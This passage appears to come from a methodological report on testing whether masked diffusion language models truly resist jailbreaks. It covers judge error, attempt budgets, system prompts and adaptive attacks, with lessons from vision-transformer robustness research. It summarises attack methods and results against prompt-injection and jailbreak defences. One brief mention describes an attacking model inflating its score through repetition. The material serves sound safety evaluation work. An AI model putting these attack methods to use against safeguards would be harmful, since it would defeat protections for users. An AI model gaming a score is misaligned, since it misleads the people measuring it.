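The formula also shows how inaccurate a judge would have to be to explain a gap like the one He and colleagues found between LLaDA-1.5 (16 percent) and Llama-3-8B (50 percent). If LLaDA-1.5's true rate were also 50 percent, TPR and FPR would have to add up to 0.32, so the judge would have to miss at least 68 percent of the harmful answers. At least 40 percent of the answers it labeled harmless would be harmful, and anyone who read a few dozen of them would notice.

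Solving the formula for α gives a corrected score:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, with both error rates estimated from human labels. When a score is low, the correction usually lowers it further, because most answers are harmless and the judge has many chances to flag one wrongly. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of long-running jailbreaks, the judge missed 18 of 122 harmful answers and flagged 15 of 157 harmless ones. With those error rates, a measured rate of 16 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 8.5 percent, and the judge overstates any true rate below about 39 percent. Judge error therefore hides a serious vulnerability only if the judge misses a large share of the target's harmful answers.

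### Why a judge may misread an unfamiliar model

That can happen when the target writes differently from the models the judge's developers had in mind. According to an earlier study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe answers for harmful ones, a mistake that was rare with other models. The choice of judge also reversed a ranking in that study. The rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

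Answer length may also affect scores. HarmBench's scores fell as answers got longer, and Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge errors explain this, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless.

Missed harmful answers are a particular concern with masked diffusion models, because a judge may give too much weight to a refusal that the model has written around harmful words. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites work in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 percent.

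*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four autoregressive models. The researchers balanced part of this set so that guessing would be right half the time. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's judge was right about 45 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. An ordinary test would give higher figures, because the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. For the same reason, the study cannot show how many harmful answers the judges miss. Using several judges at once did not eliminate the errors, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

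### Auditing the judge with human labels

To audit a judge, people label a sample of answers from each model under each attack, without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. The sample has to include answers that the judge called harmless. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes an audit that covered only answers the judge flagged as harmful. For one combination of attack and target, the success rate fell from 36.7 to 11.7 percent after human labeling. Such an audit can only lower a score, so it can't reveal a vulnerability that the judge missed.

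If a benchmark has 100 requests and one answer to each, the simplest solution is to label all 100 answers and do without the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when it is better to use the labels to correct a judge that has scored a very large set of answers. If the judge is right about 95 percent of both harmful and harmless answers, the corrected score is more precise than direct labelling only when the true rate of harmful answers is between about 6 and 94 percent, and a very safe model falls below that range. They also tested seven current judges on comparisons between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat direct labelling.

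Correction makes more sense for a test with thousands of answers. In one example, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, and the measured score is 30 percent. About 200 labels narrow the confidence interval to 10 percentage points. The method assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the labelled sample as on the full test, so labels for Llama's answers can't be used to correct LLaDA's score.

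Human labellers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a tester treats imperfect human labels as the truth, the estimated error rates describe the judge's agreement with the labellers, not its accuracy. At a minimum, a second person should label part of the sample, and the two labellers should use a written policy to settle their disagreements.

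If the corrected rates for the two models are about equal, the judge's errors account for the gap. If most of the gap remains, the tester can examine the attempts next.

### The number of attempts

A request that succeeds with probability p on each try succeeds at least once in K independent tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each answer independently has a probability p = 0.01 of success, the chance that at least one of K = 392 answers succeeds is 98 percent. A published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat reported a success rate of 89 percent for a method that varies the decoding settings and 31 percent for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the first method generated 392 answers to each request and counted the most promising one, while GCG generated only one answer. The two rates measure different things, so the comparison does not show that the first method is better.

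Repeating a request many times can produce a high success rate even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature of 2.0, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88 percent on this model. If an older model's published score allowed 50 tries and a new model's score allowed one, the new model could look much safer for that reason alone.

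The 83 percent overstates the danger because many of the 160 requests were not harmful. Repeated attempts also increase the chance of a false alarm from the judge. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will score about 40 percent after 50 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

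The effect of extra attempts also depends on how the risk is spread across requests. In an invented example, two models both score 10 percent with one try per request, so a single-attempt test cannot tell them apart. The first has a 10 percent chance of failing on each try, whatever the request, and after 20 tries it scores about 88 percent. The second always fails on the same tenth of the requests and never on the others, so it still scores 10 percent.

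Decoding settings can change this spread. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the single-attempt success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat stayed near 20 percent under most settings. But at higher temperatures, more requests had at least a small chance of success, so the success rate over 49 attempts rose.

Extra attempts may help an attacker more against one architecture than another. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two small models trained on the same data. In a sample of 1,000 texts from each model, 93.4 percent of the diffusion model's texts had a unique opening, compared with 3.3 percent of the autoregressive model's. The comparison did not cover safety, but it is a reason to test both kinds of model with several attempts. Repeating the same prompt is useful only if the model runs with some randomness, because otherwise it will give the same answer every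 time.

### Comparing models on an equal budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes making attempts comparable by counting every answer from the target as one call, including refusals and answers generated while the attack is still warming up. The tester then reports the success rate at each budget, such as 5, 20 or 100 calls per request.

When 11 attacks were re-run on five autoregressive models, their ranking depended on the number of calls allowed. Within 5 calls to Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5 percent of HarmBench's requests, and Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered versions of a request, succeeded on 43.5 percent. With 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0 percent and TAP on 91.5 percent.

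An equal budget does not settle which model is safer, because the gap between two models can still depend on the attack. These are the HarmBench rates for two of the models with 100 calls:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 79.5% | 30.5% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 22.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 71.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 97.0% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b looks perfectly safe when tested with Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for varied prompts, but about as vulnerable as Llama when tested with ReNeLLM. However, ReNeLLM needed an average of 7.1 calls to break gpt-oss-120b and only 2.5 to break Llama, so a test that stopped after two or three calls would probably have shown a larger gap between the two models.

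The zero also depended on which model wrote the attack prompts. The table's results used Qwen2.5 7B. When He, Wen and colleagues switched to Mistral 7B and changed nothing else, the Rainbow Teaming rate on gpt-oss-120b rose to 22 percent. On JailbreakBench, the same switch lowered the rate from 47 to 26 percent. A tester who gets a very low score from this kind of attack should therefore repeat it with a different model writing the prompts.

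Llama Guard 4 judged these tests, and the rates may include many incomplete answers, as its verdicts on Dream did. The protocol also leaves out multi-turn conversations and the amount of computation each call requires. When comparing results with diffusion models, testers should also report the number of generation steps, because the computation per call can vary widely.

If the gap closes when the number of calls is equal, the difference in calls explains it. If the gap persists at equal numbers of calls, from one to a hundred, and with a second writer, the tester can set this explanation aside.

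### System prompts and other settings

The system prompt can matter as much as the budget. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, built attacks on seven autoregressive models without a special system prompt. They then sent the same attacks after adding ordinary system prompts that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2 to 58 percent. Another's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54 to 2 percent under one of the personalities.

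No personality was consistently safe or unsafe. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities made the attack more successful than it was with no personality. The models refused every plain harmful request under all the system prompts, so a test without attacks would not have revealed the problem.

Park and colleagues varied only the system prompt and set the temperature to zero, so random sampling does not explain the changes. Their largest shift, 56 points, is bigger than the 34-point gap between LLaDA-1.5 and Llama-3-8B. A fair comparison therefore needs to test each model with the same set of system prompts, including the one the product will use. If the models' score ranges overlap widely, a difference under one prompt is weak evidence that one model is safer.

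### Requests the model cannot follow or refuses on sight

Many attacks bury a request in a long or unusual prompt, and a weaker model may give a harmless answer only because it loses track of what it should do. Another model may understand the prompt but refuse because it looks like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asks for. In either case, the low score is weak evidence of how the model handles harmful content.

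Harmless requests make a good control. For each harmful request, the tester writes a harmless one of similar length and difficulty, such as a request for a library's login page to match one for a phishing page. The tester sends each harmless request unchanged, then again with the attack's transformation applied. People sort the answers into useful answers, confused answers and refusals.

- If the model answers the transformed harmless requests well and refuses the harmful ones, it is responding to the content, and the low score is evidence of safety against this attack.
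- If it gives confused answers to the transformed harmless requests but handles the plain ones, the transformation is too hard for it.
- If it refuses the transformed harmless requests but answers the plain ones, it is reacting to the form of the prompt.

The tester can also use the control to adjust roughly for ability, by dividing each model's attack success rate by its rate of useful answers to the transformed harmless requests. Suppose an attack succeeds on 38 percent of harmful requests to model A and 12 percent to model B, while A gives useful answers to 95 percent of the harmless requests and B to 30 percent. The adjusted rate is 40 percent for both models, so B's limited ability could explain the whole gap. This assumes that each model understands harmful and harmless requests equally often, which the tester should check by reading some of the failed answers.

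Limited ability does protect a model, since an attacker gets nothing useful from a confused answer. But the protection may disappear with the next version, and it does not help against an attacker who writes more simply. A buyer who plans to upgrade shouldn't count it as safety.

Refusing prompts because they look like a known attack also gives only narrow protection. He, Wen and colleagues tested an attack that combines several kinds of disguise, with up to 20 calls per request. When they removed the layer with the most recognisable form, the attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 46 to 57 percent, and the share of calls blocked by the provider's filter fell from 40.4 to 15.1 percent. On GPT-5, removing the same layer lowered the success rate from 85 to 49 percent. They suggest that Claude is sensitive to that form but do not claim to have proved it. They did not test harmless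 requests in the same form, so it is unclear whether Claude would refuse those too.

### Scores below the plain-request baseline

Another warning sign, and one that is easier to check, is an attack that succeeds less often than the plain request, as AutoDAN did on MMaDA. Some systems in the MLCommons benchmark also scored as safer under attack than without one. An attacker can always send the plain request, so the attack's lower success rate understates the model's risk.

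AutoDAN-Turbo scored 3 points lower than plain requests on LLaDA, which chance could easily explain in a test with 100 requests. To judge such a small gap, the tester should count the requests that succeeded only when sent plainly and those that succeeded only with the attack. If the first number is much larger, the attack is probably a poor fit for the model.

The two tests also need the same attempt budget, because 50 attempts with an attack will often beat a single plain request even if the attack adds nothing. The final report should count a request as successful if either the plain or the attacked version got a harmful answer within that budget.

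### Inherited weights and safety training

If a score is still low after these checks, something about the model is probably the cause, but it may not be the architecture. A converted model such as Dream may have inherited its resistance from its autoregressive parent. In *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026), the diffusion model's architecture differs from its parent's only in that each position can also use the text to its right.

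*BYOD* (2026), which presents another way to convert models, warns that converted models inherit unsafe behaviours from their parents. According to *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, they also inherit internal safety features. The attack in that study that transferred so well to Dream and Fast-dLLM-v2 worked about equally well on their parent, Qwen2.5. But an attack that strong works on most models, so it could easily fail to reveal a moderate difference between a converted model and its parent.

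Comparing parent and child directly is a good way to separate lineage from architecture, because the two models share a starting point. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such pairs, Qwen2.5 with Dream and Llama 2 with DiffuLLaMA, on language and arithmetic tasks. But conversion changes the training objective, the training data and the way the model generates text together, so the paper attributes the differences to conversion as a whole.

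Kong and colleagues also found that parent and child can differ in ability. Dream solved 47.7 percent of a set of number puzzles and Qwen2.5 solved 23.6 percent, while Qwen2.5 was better at working out who received something in a short story. To compare how the models worked internally, they used only examples that both models got right. A safety tester can similarly keep only the attacks whose harmless versions both models can follow. The attacks kept will be easier than the full set, so the tester should report results for both sets.

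A matched-pair test of safety would go as follows:

1. Take one autoregressive base model and make two copies.
2. Convert one copy to diffusion. Train the other for equally long on the same data, but keep it autoregressive.
3. Give both copies the same safety training.
4. Run the harmless-request control on both.
5. Attack both with the same requests, attempt budget, system prompts and audited judge.
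6. Repeat with other base models and random seeds.

The last step matters because random variation in training can change a model's weaknesses, as Chang and colleagues found in their study of 150 small models.

If the diffusion copies are consistently harder to jailbreak, conversion made the difference. If both kinds of copy resist equally well, the low score came from the shared weights or the safety training. Buyers will rarely have the resources for all six steps, but they can still compare a converted model with its published parent. The two may have had different safety training, so a difference in their scores is weaker evidence about diffusion.

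Adding a diffusion model trained from scratch to the comparison gives further evidence. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) does this for reasoning, comparing LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, with Qwen2.5 and Dream, a diffusion model adapted from Qwen2.5. The researchers asked each model to give its answer either before or after its reasoning. Order made little difference to LLaDA's accuracy, more to Dream's and the most to Qwen2.5's, so they concluded that training matters as well as architecture. If Dream's score on a jailbreak test also fell between the other two, that would suggest it had kept some of Qwen2.5's behaviour.

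The cleanest design is to train both kinds of model from scratch on identical data, as *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* does. Even there, the models were at different stages after equal training, because the autoregressive one learned faster and began to overfit earlier. The models were also small, and a jailbreak test would need models capable enough to give useful answers to harmful requests. DiffusionGemma avoids the problem of unequal training because the same weights can generate text autoregressively or by diffusion.

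### The checks and their readings

| Explanation for the low score | Check | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge misses harmful answers | Label answers from each model by hand, including those judged harmless | The gap closes after correction | The gap remains |
| The models had different numbers of attempts | Plot success against the number of calls for each model | The gap closes at equal budgets | The gap persists at every budget |
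| The attack's writer model was a poor choice | Repeat the attack with a second writer | The score rises sharply | The score hardly changes |
| The settings differed | Run the models with the same set of system prompts, and vary the decoding settings | The models' ranges overlap widely | One model stays lower throughout |
| The model cannot follow the transformed request | Apply the transformation to harmless requests | Confused answers | Useful answers |
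| The model refuses anything that looks like an attack | Apply the transformation to harmless requests | Refusals | Useful answers |
| The attack does not fit the model | Compare it with plain requests on an equal budget | The attack scores clearly lower | The attack scores higher, though it may still be weak |
| The resistance comes from inherited weights or safety training | Compare a converted model with its autoregressive parent, after the same safety training | Both resist equally well | Only the converted model resists, across several pairs |

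## Testing with attacks adapted to the model

Testing how a model would hold up against someone who had studied it takes attacks designed for that model. Existing attacks can't show this, though they can expose a faulty judge or an uneven attempt budget. Researchers have run such tailored tests on image classifiers for more than a decade. Their dispute over the vision transformer, then a new architecture, closely resembles the one over diffusion language models.

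### Why a failed attack proves little

A claim that a model is robust covers every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of yet. Let 𝒯 be the set of those attacks and α_τ(L) the success probability of attack τ against model L. The model's vulnerability is the success probability of the best attack:

V(L) = max α_τ(L), over all τ in 𝒯.

No attack's success rate can exceed the maximum, so each α_τ(L) is a lower bound on V(L). Sampling and judge errors aside, GCG's rates show that V is at least 0.16 for LLaDA-1.5 and at least 0.50 for Llama-3-8B. They set no upper limit for either model, so LLaDA-1.5 could still be the more vulnerable one. Context nesting's success rate raises LLaDA-1.5's lower bound to 0.87, and a better attack might raise Llama-3-8B's just as far.

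Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a defender can establish the claim only by showing that no attack can succeed. Testers can't try everything, so their best evidence is a serious search that found no successful attack.

### Obfuscated gradients

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The usual way to find one is to compute a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, then take a small step in that direction and repeat. If the gradient is uninformative, the search fails even when many adversarial examples exist.

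Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, which arise in three ways:

- Some defences included a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding.
- Others added randomness, so a gradient computed from one random draw was misleading.
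- Others ran the network many times in a row, feeding each output back in, which made the gradient vanish or explode.

The researchers got around each problem by replacing the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, averaging over many random draws, or reformulating the optimisation. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0 and 9 percent for six of the seven defences and to 55 percent for the seventh. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, did not obfuscate gradients and kept an accuracy of 47 percent. So an adapted attack doesn't always break its target, and surviving one is much better evidence that a defence works.

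The generation process of a masked diffusion model can have all three features, even though nobody designed it to resist attack. The model makes discrete word choices, may re-mask positions at random, and feeds each draft into the next step. An autoregressive model also makes discrete choices, but GCG avoids them by directly computing the probability of a fixed opening to the response. A gradient-based search may therefore fail on a masked diffusion model for reasons unrelated to safety.

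Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient-based search is failing:

- Attacks with a single step do better than attacks with many.
- Attacks without access to the model's internals do better than attacks with access.
- The attack doesn't reach 100 percent success even when it may change the image without limit.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

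LLaDA-1.5 shows the second sign, because GCG did far worse than context nesting, which only sends text. The sign is weaker evidence here than for images, where both kinds of attack choose from the same set of permitted changes. GCG can only append a string to the prompt, whereas context nesting can rewrite all of it.

Some defences obfuscate gradients without showing these signs, so the absence of the signs proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objecting that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test.

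### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

By 2020, developers tested nearly every new defence for image classifiers with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although most had passed their developers' own adaptive tests.

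They needed no new techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Using GCG unchanged on a diffusion model has the same problem.

Another mistake is to give the attack an inconsistent objective. The objective is the number that the attack tries to improve, and Tramèr and colleagues call it consistent if higher values mean strictly stronger attacks. With an inconsistent objective, an attack can fail even if the search finds the best possible value. GCG's objective, the likelihood of an affirmative opening, is probably inconsistent for LLaDA-1.5 because the model often drops an early "Sure".

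The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues added complexity only when a simple attack failed, because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

### The case of vision transformers

These studies tested defences added to a model, whereas the supposed protection of vision transformers, like that of diffusion language models, came from the architecture itself.

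Convolutional networks, long the standard image models, process an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. In 2021, several groups reported that vision transformers resisted attacks better. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found this both for direct attacks and for attacks transferred from other models. They plausibly suggested that transformers rely less on fine, high-frequency patterns, which many attacks disturb. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, agreed after tests on 1,000 images. Their tests included an adaptive attack, but it was adapted to random transformations of the image, not to the way transformers relate patches.

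*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) measured how well attacks on one architecture worked on the other. The researchers altered images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, until a large convolutional network called BiT mislabelled them, and 5.7 percent of those images also fooled a transformer. A benchmark made of all the altered images would have put the transformer's robust accuracy, the share of images it still labels correctly under attack, at about 94 percent. Attacking the transformer directly, with the same limit on changes to the image, reduced its robust accuracy to 0. In the notation used for jailbreaks, α(B, A) was 5.7 percent and α(B, B) was 100 percent.

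Attacks transferred much better within a model family. Images built on one transformer fooled a larger one 88.9 percent of the time. Transfer rates also differed by direction. Images built on the larger transformer fooled BiT 42.5 percent of the time.

The attacks themselves caused some of the poor transfer. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) attribute the low transfer from transformers to other models entirely to attack procedures that left much of the information inside a transformer unused. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that attacks redesigned around the transformer's structure transferred between models with very different architectures.

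### Matched training

Another problem with the early comparisons was that they set a convolutional network of about 25 million parameters against a transformer of about 86 million, trained on different data and in different ways. To fix this, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, and trained them to almost identical accuracy on ordinary images (76.9 and 76.8 percent).

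Most of the transformer's advantage disappeared. DeiT-S still led by 22.1 to 17.8 percent under a strong attack limited to very small changes, but both models fell to 0 with changes of the usual size. After adversarial training, DeiT-S led by 9 points until the researchers gave ResNet-50 the activation function that transformers use, a small component within each layer, which removed the lead. Under an attack that pastes patches onto the image, DeiT-S initially appeared to be 28 points ahead, but ResNet-50 overtook it when trained with some of the same data augmentation.

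Shao and colleagues later objected that a single training recipe can favour one architecture, and that it is fairer to compare models as their own designers tuned them. Other researchers' figures give this objection some support. Under nominally the same attack as Bai and colleagues used, at the same small strength, the official release of DeiT-S scored 51.9 percent and the official ResNet-50 scored 25.4 percent. Both did better than Bai and colleagues' versions, and the transformer, DeiT-S, gained far more.

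The firm considering LLaDA-1.5 needs a comparison of official releases for its decision, because that shows what a buyer would get. Only a comparison of models with matched training would justify expecting the next diffusion model to be safe too, because it shows what the architecture contributes.

### An attack built for transformers

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, asked whether existing attacks had favoured transformers because researchers had developed them for convolutional networks. Their attack can change a single patch, the unit that a transformer works with, by any amount. For DeiT-S, one patch is 1/196 of the image. For convolutional networks, they chose the patch with a different method, the one that worked best on that architecture, so they tested each kind of model with an attack suited to it.

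The ranking reversed. These are robust accuracies, so higher numbers mean a safer model:

| Study and test | DeiT-S (transformer) | ResNet-50 (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: strong attack, very small changes | 22.1% | 17.8% |
| Same attack, changes of the usual size | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same attack after adversarial training | 35.5% | 26.4% |
| Same, with the transformer's activation function in both | 35.5% | 35.5% |
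| Pasted patches, each model's usual training | 47.7% | 19.7% |
| Pasted patches, ResNet-50 with added augmentation | 47.7% | 52.4% |
| Fu and colleagues: standard gradient attack, official models | 53.7% | 35.0% |
| Patch-Fool on one patch, official models | 6.3% | 24.0% |

Patch-Fool also changed the threat model, because its scrambled patch is visible and the earlier attacks were meant to be imperceptible. When Fu and colleagues limited how much each pixel in the patch could change, DeiT-S had higher accuracy than ResNet-50 at the lowest limit (66.8 percent to 51.2) and lower accuracy at the highest (14.5 percent to 24.6). The result shows that transformers are weaker against strong, concentrated changes, but it does not overturn their advantage against faint ones.

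*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) describes a weakness that attacks can exploit without a visible patch. Standard attacks tend to alter high-frequency detail, which convolutional networks rely on more than transformers do. When the researchers instead altered an image's phase, roughly the position of its wave patterns, transformers were often more vulnerable than convolutional networks. For ResNets, changing pixels was the strongest of the attacks they compared. DeiT-S behaved more like a ResNet than the other transformers did, and the researchers attribute this to its training with a convolutional teacher.

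### What remained of the claim

Transformers kept a clear advantage on unusual images that nobody had optimised to fool them. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on naturally difficult photographs and by 4.7 points on images with altered textures. Further tests linked this advantage mainly to the architecture, not the training recipe. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, likewise concludes that the early robustness claims often rested on unfair comparisons, but it credits transformers with better results on the difficult photographs.

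For deliberate attacks, the answer still depends on the attack and the training. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit with its own benchmark, reports that adversarially trained transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Mahmood and colleagues also found a practical use for the poor transfer of attacks between models. A system that picked at random between a transformer and BiT resisted attackers who had no access to the models' internals far better than a single transformer or an ordinary convolutional network. But attackers with full access who targeted both models at once succeeded 74 to 92 percent of the time.

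Diffusion language models could end up in a similar position, resisting copied jailbreaks but not attacks designed around them.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models repeated many of the mistakes made with image classifiers. Developers tested defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or ran generic algorithms such as GCG with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences with methods adjusted to each one. The paper was published in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference.

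Their attacks share a loop: propose candidates, score the system's responses, select the most promising and update the search. They ran it in four ways:

- Gradient search uses the model's internals. The researchers consider it unreliable for language models and used it on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model to write better attempts from the scores it receives.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of attempts and has a language model revise the best ones.
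- Human testers, more than 500 of them, competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Only two of the twelve tests concerned jailbreaks, and the other ten prompt injection. On HarmBench, the attacks succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers, a training method.

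For eight set-ups on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, Nasr and colleagues report both the benchmark's static attack and their evolutionary search:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
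| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini had a perfect score on the static attack, even with no defence, but the search broke it in about half to four fifths of cases. The static test therefore greatly overstated GPT-5 Mini's safety, although it ranked the two models correctly, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was also easier to break by search.

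MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection, shows why ranking can fail too. Training cut the success rate of static attacks from 35 to 5 percent, but the search still succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent on ordinary Llama. A static benchmark would therefore have shown a large safety gain where there was almost none, though the attacker did need more queries, with the median before the first success rising from 14 to 37.

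An attack can also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON is a defence that detects hidden instructions by comparing two runs of the model. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker had no knowledge of the defence and 95 percent when the attacker knew its design.

### Attackers that learn from refusals

*The Attacker Moves Second* had to fit its attacks to each defence by hand. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at ICML 2026, uses language models to adapt the attacks. In each of its 21 scenarios, an attacking model reads the target's earlier replies and changes its approach over as many as 15 rounds, while the target starts afresh each round.

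The attackers succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time in the first round and 8.3 to 19.0 percent of the time over 15 rounds. Repetition may explain part of this increase, since an attack with a 1 percent chance on each try would succeed at least once in 15 independent tries about 14 percent of the time. A tester can find out how much the feedback adds by giving the same attacker 15 first attempts without showing it any replies.

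The choice of attacker also mattered, since three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Overall failure rates were similar, at 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1 percent for GPT-5.4, but in one scenario Claude failed 60 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7 percent. A buyer whose product resembles that scenario would learn little from the overall rate.

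These results weaken the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Language models can now do much of the adapting, but people still found attacks that the automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* missed.

### A procedure for the evaluator

Testing LLaDA-1.5, or any model with an unfamiliar design, starts with written hypotheses about why the existing attacks failed. The model may correct harmful drafts while generating them, the attack's objective may not suit the way the model generates text, a separate filter may be blocking the prompts, or safety training may have taught the model to recognise harmful requests. Each hypothesis should come with a prediction. For example, if a filter is responsible, the success rate should rise when the tester switches it off. If refusal depends on how the model generates text, the rate should change with the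 decoding settings. Tramèr and colleagues formed their hypotheses by reading each defence's paper and source code. A tester with only a chat window has less information and should report that limitation.

The next step is to choose an objective that fits the way the model writes. For a masked diffusion model, scoring the finished answer makes more sense than scoring its opening. Before running any search, the tester can check the objective for consistency by using it to score a few hundred saved answers and seeing whether the harmful ones score highest. A yes-or-no verdict from the judge is consistent, but it doesn't show which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model grade each attempt from 1 to 10 and describe what had happened.

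Searches also exploit flaws in the score. Against StruQ, one of the twelve defences, the attacking model learned to raise its score through repetition alone, so the higher score did not measure any weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, and other testers should do the same.

Before trusting a low result, the tester should confirm that the search works on a deliberately weakened copy of the model. An earlier version with the same architecture and lighter safety training is suitable if it still refuses most plain requests. Suppose a search succeeds on 85 percent of requests to the weakened copy and 12 percent to the finished model. The search works on this architecture, so the 12 percent is informative. If it succeeds on only 14 percent of requests to the weakened copy, the search itself is probably ineffective. Athalye and colleagues' test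 with unlimited changes to the input serves the same purpose for images, because any working attack should then succeed every time. A buyer who can't get a weakened copy can use another model of the same type with known weaknesses, such as LLaDA, although a success there is less conclusive.

The tester then raises the number of attempts allowed until the success rate levels off. In Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search, this usually happened after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed. But a plateau may only mean that the search is stuck. Their reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel, another of the twelve defences, made little progress until it found a few attempts that partly worked, then improved abruptly. Several independent runs from different starting points are a better check than one long run.

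Human testers come last because their time is expensive, but the test is incomplete without them. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69 percent, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Part of the gap arose because hundreds of people were compared with a single run of the search. Among the three participants who tried every scenario, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search. A small firm should therefore look for one or two skilled testers, tell them how the model and its defences work, and let them use the automated search as well.

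The final figure is the share of requests for which at least one method within the agreed threat model obtained a harmful answer. The report should also describe the failed attacks, so that the next tester can see what has not been tried. A useful result for LLaDA-1.5 would read something like "Three testers with full access to the model spent two weeks and up to 800 queries per request, and obtained harmful answers to 9 of 100 requests."

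### Comparability and expense

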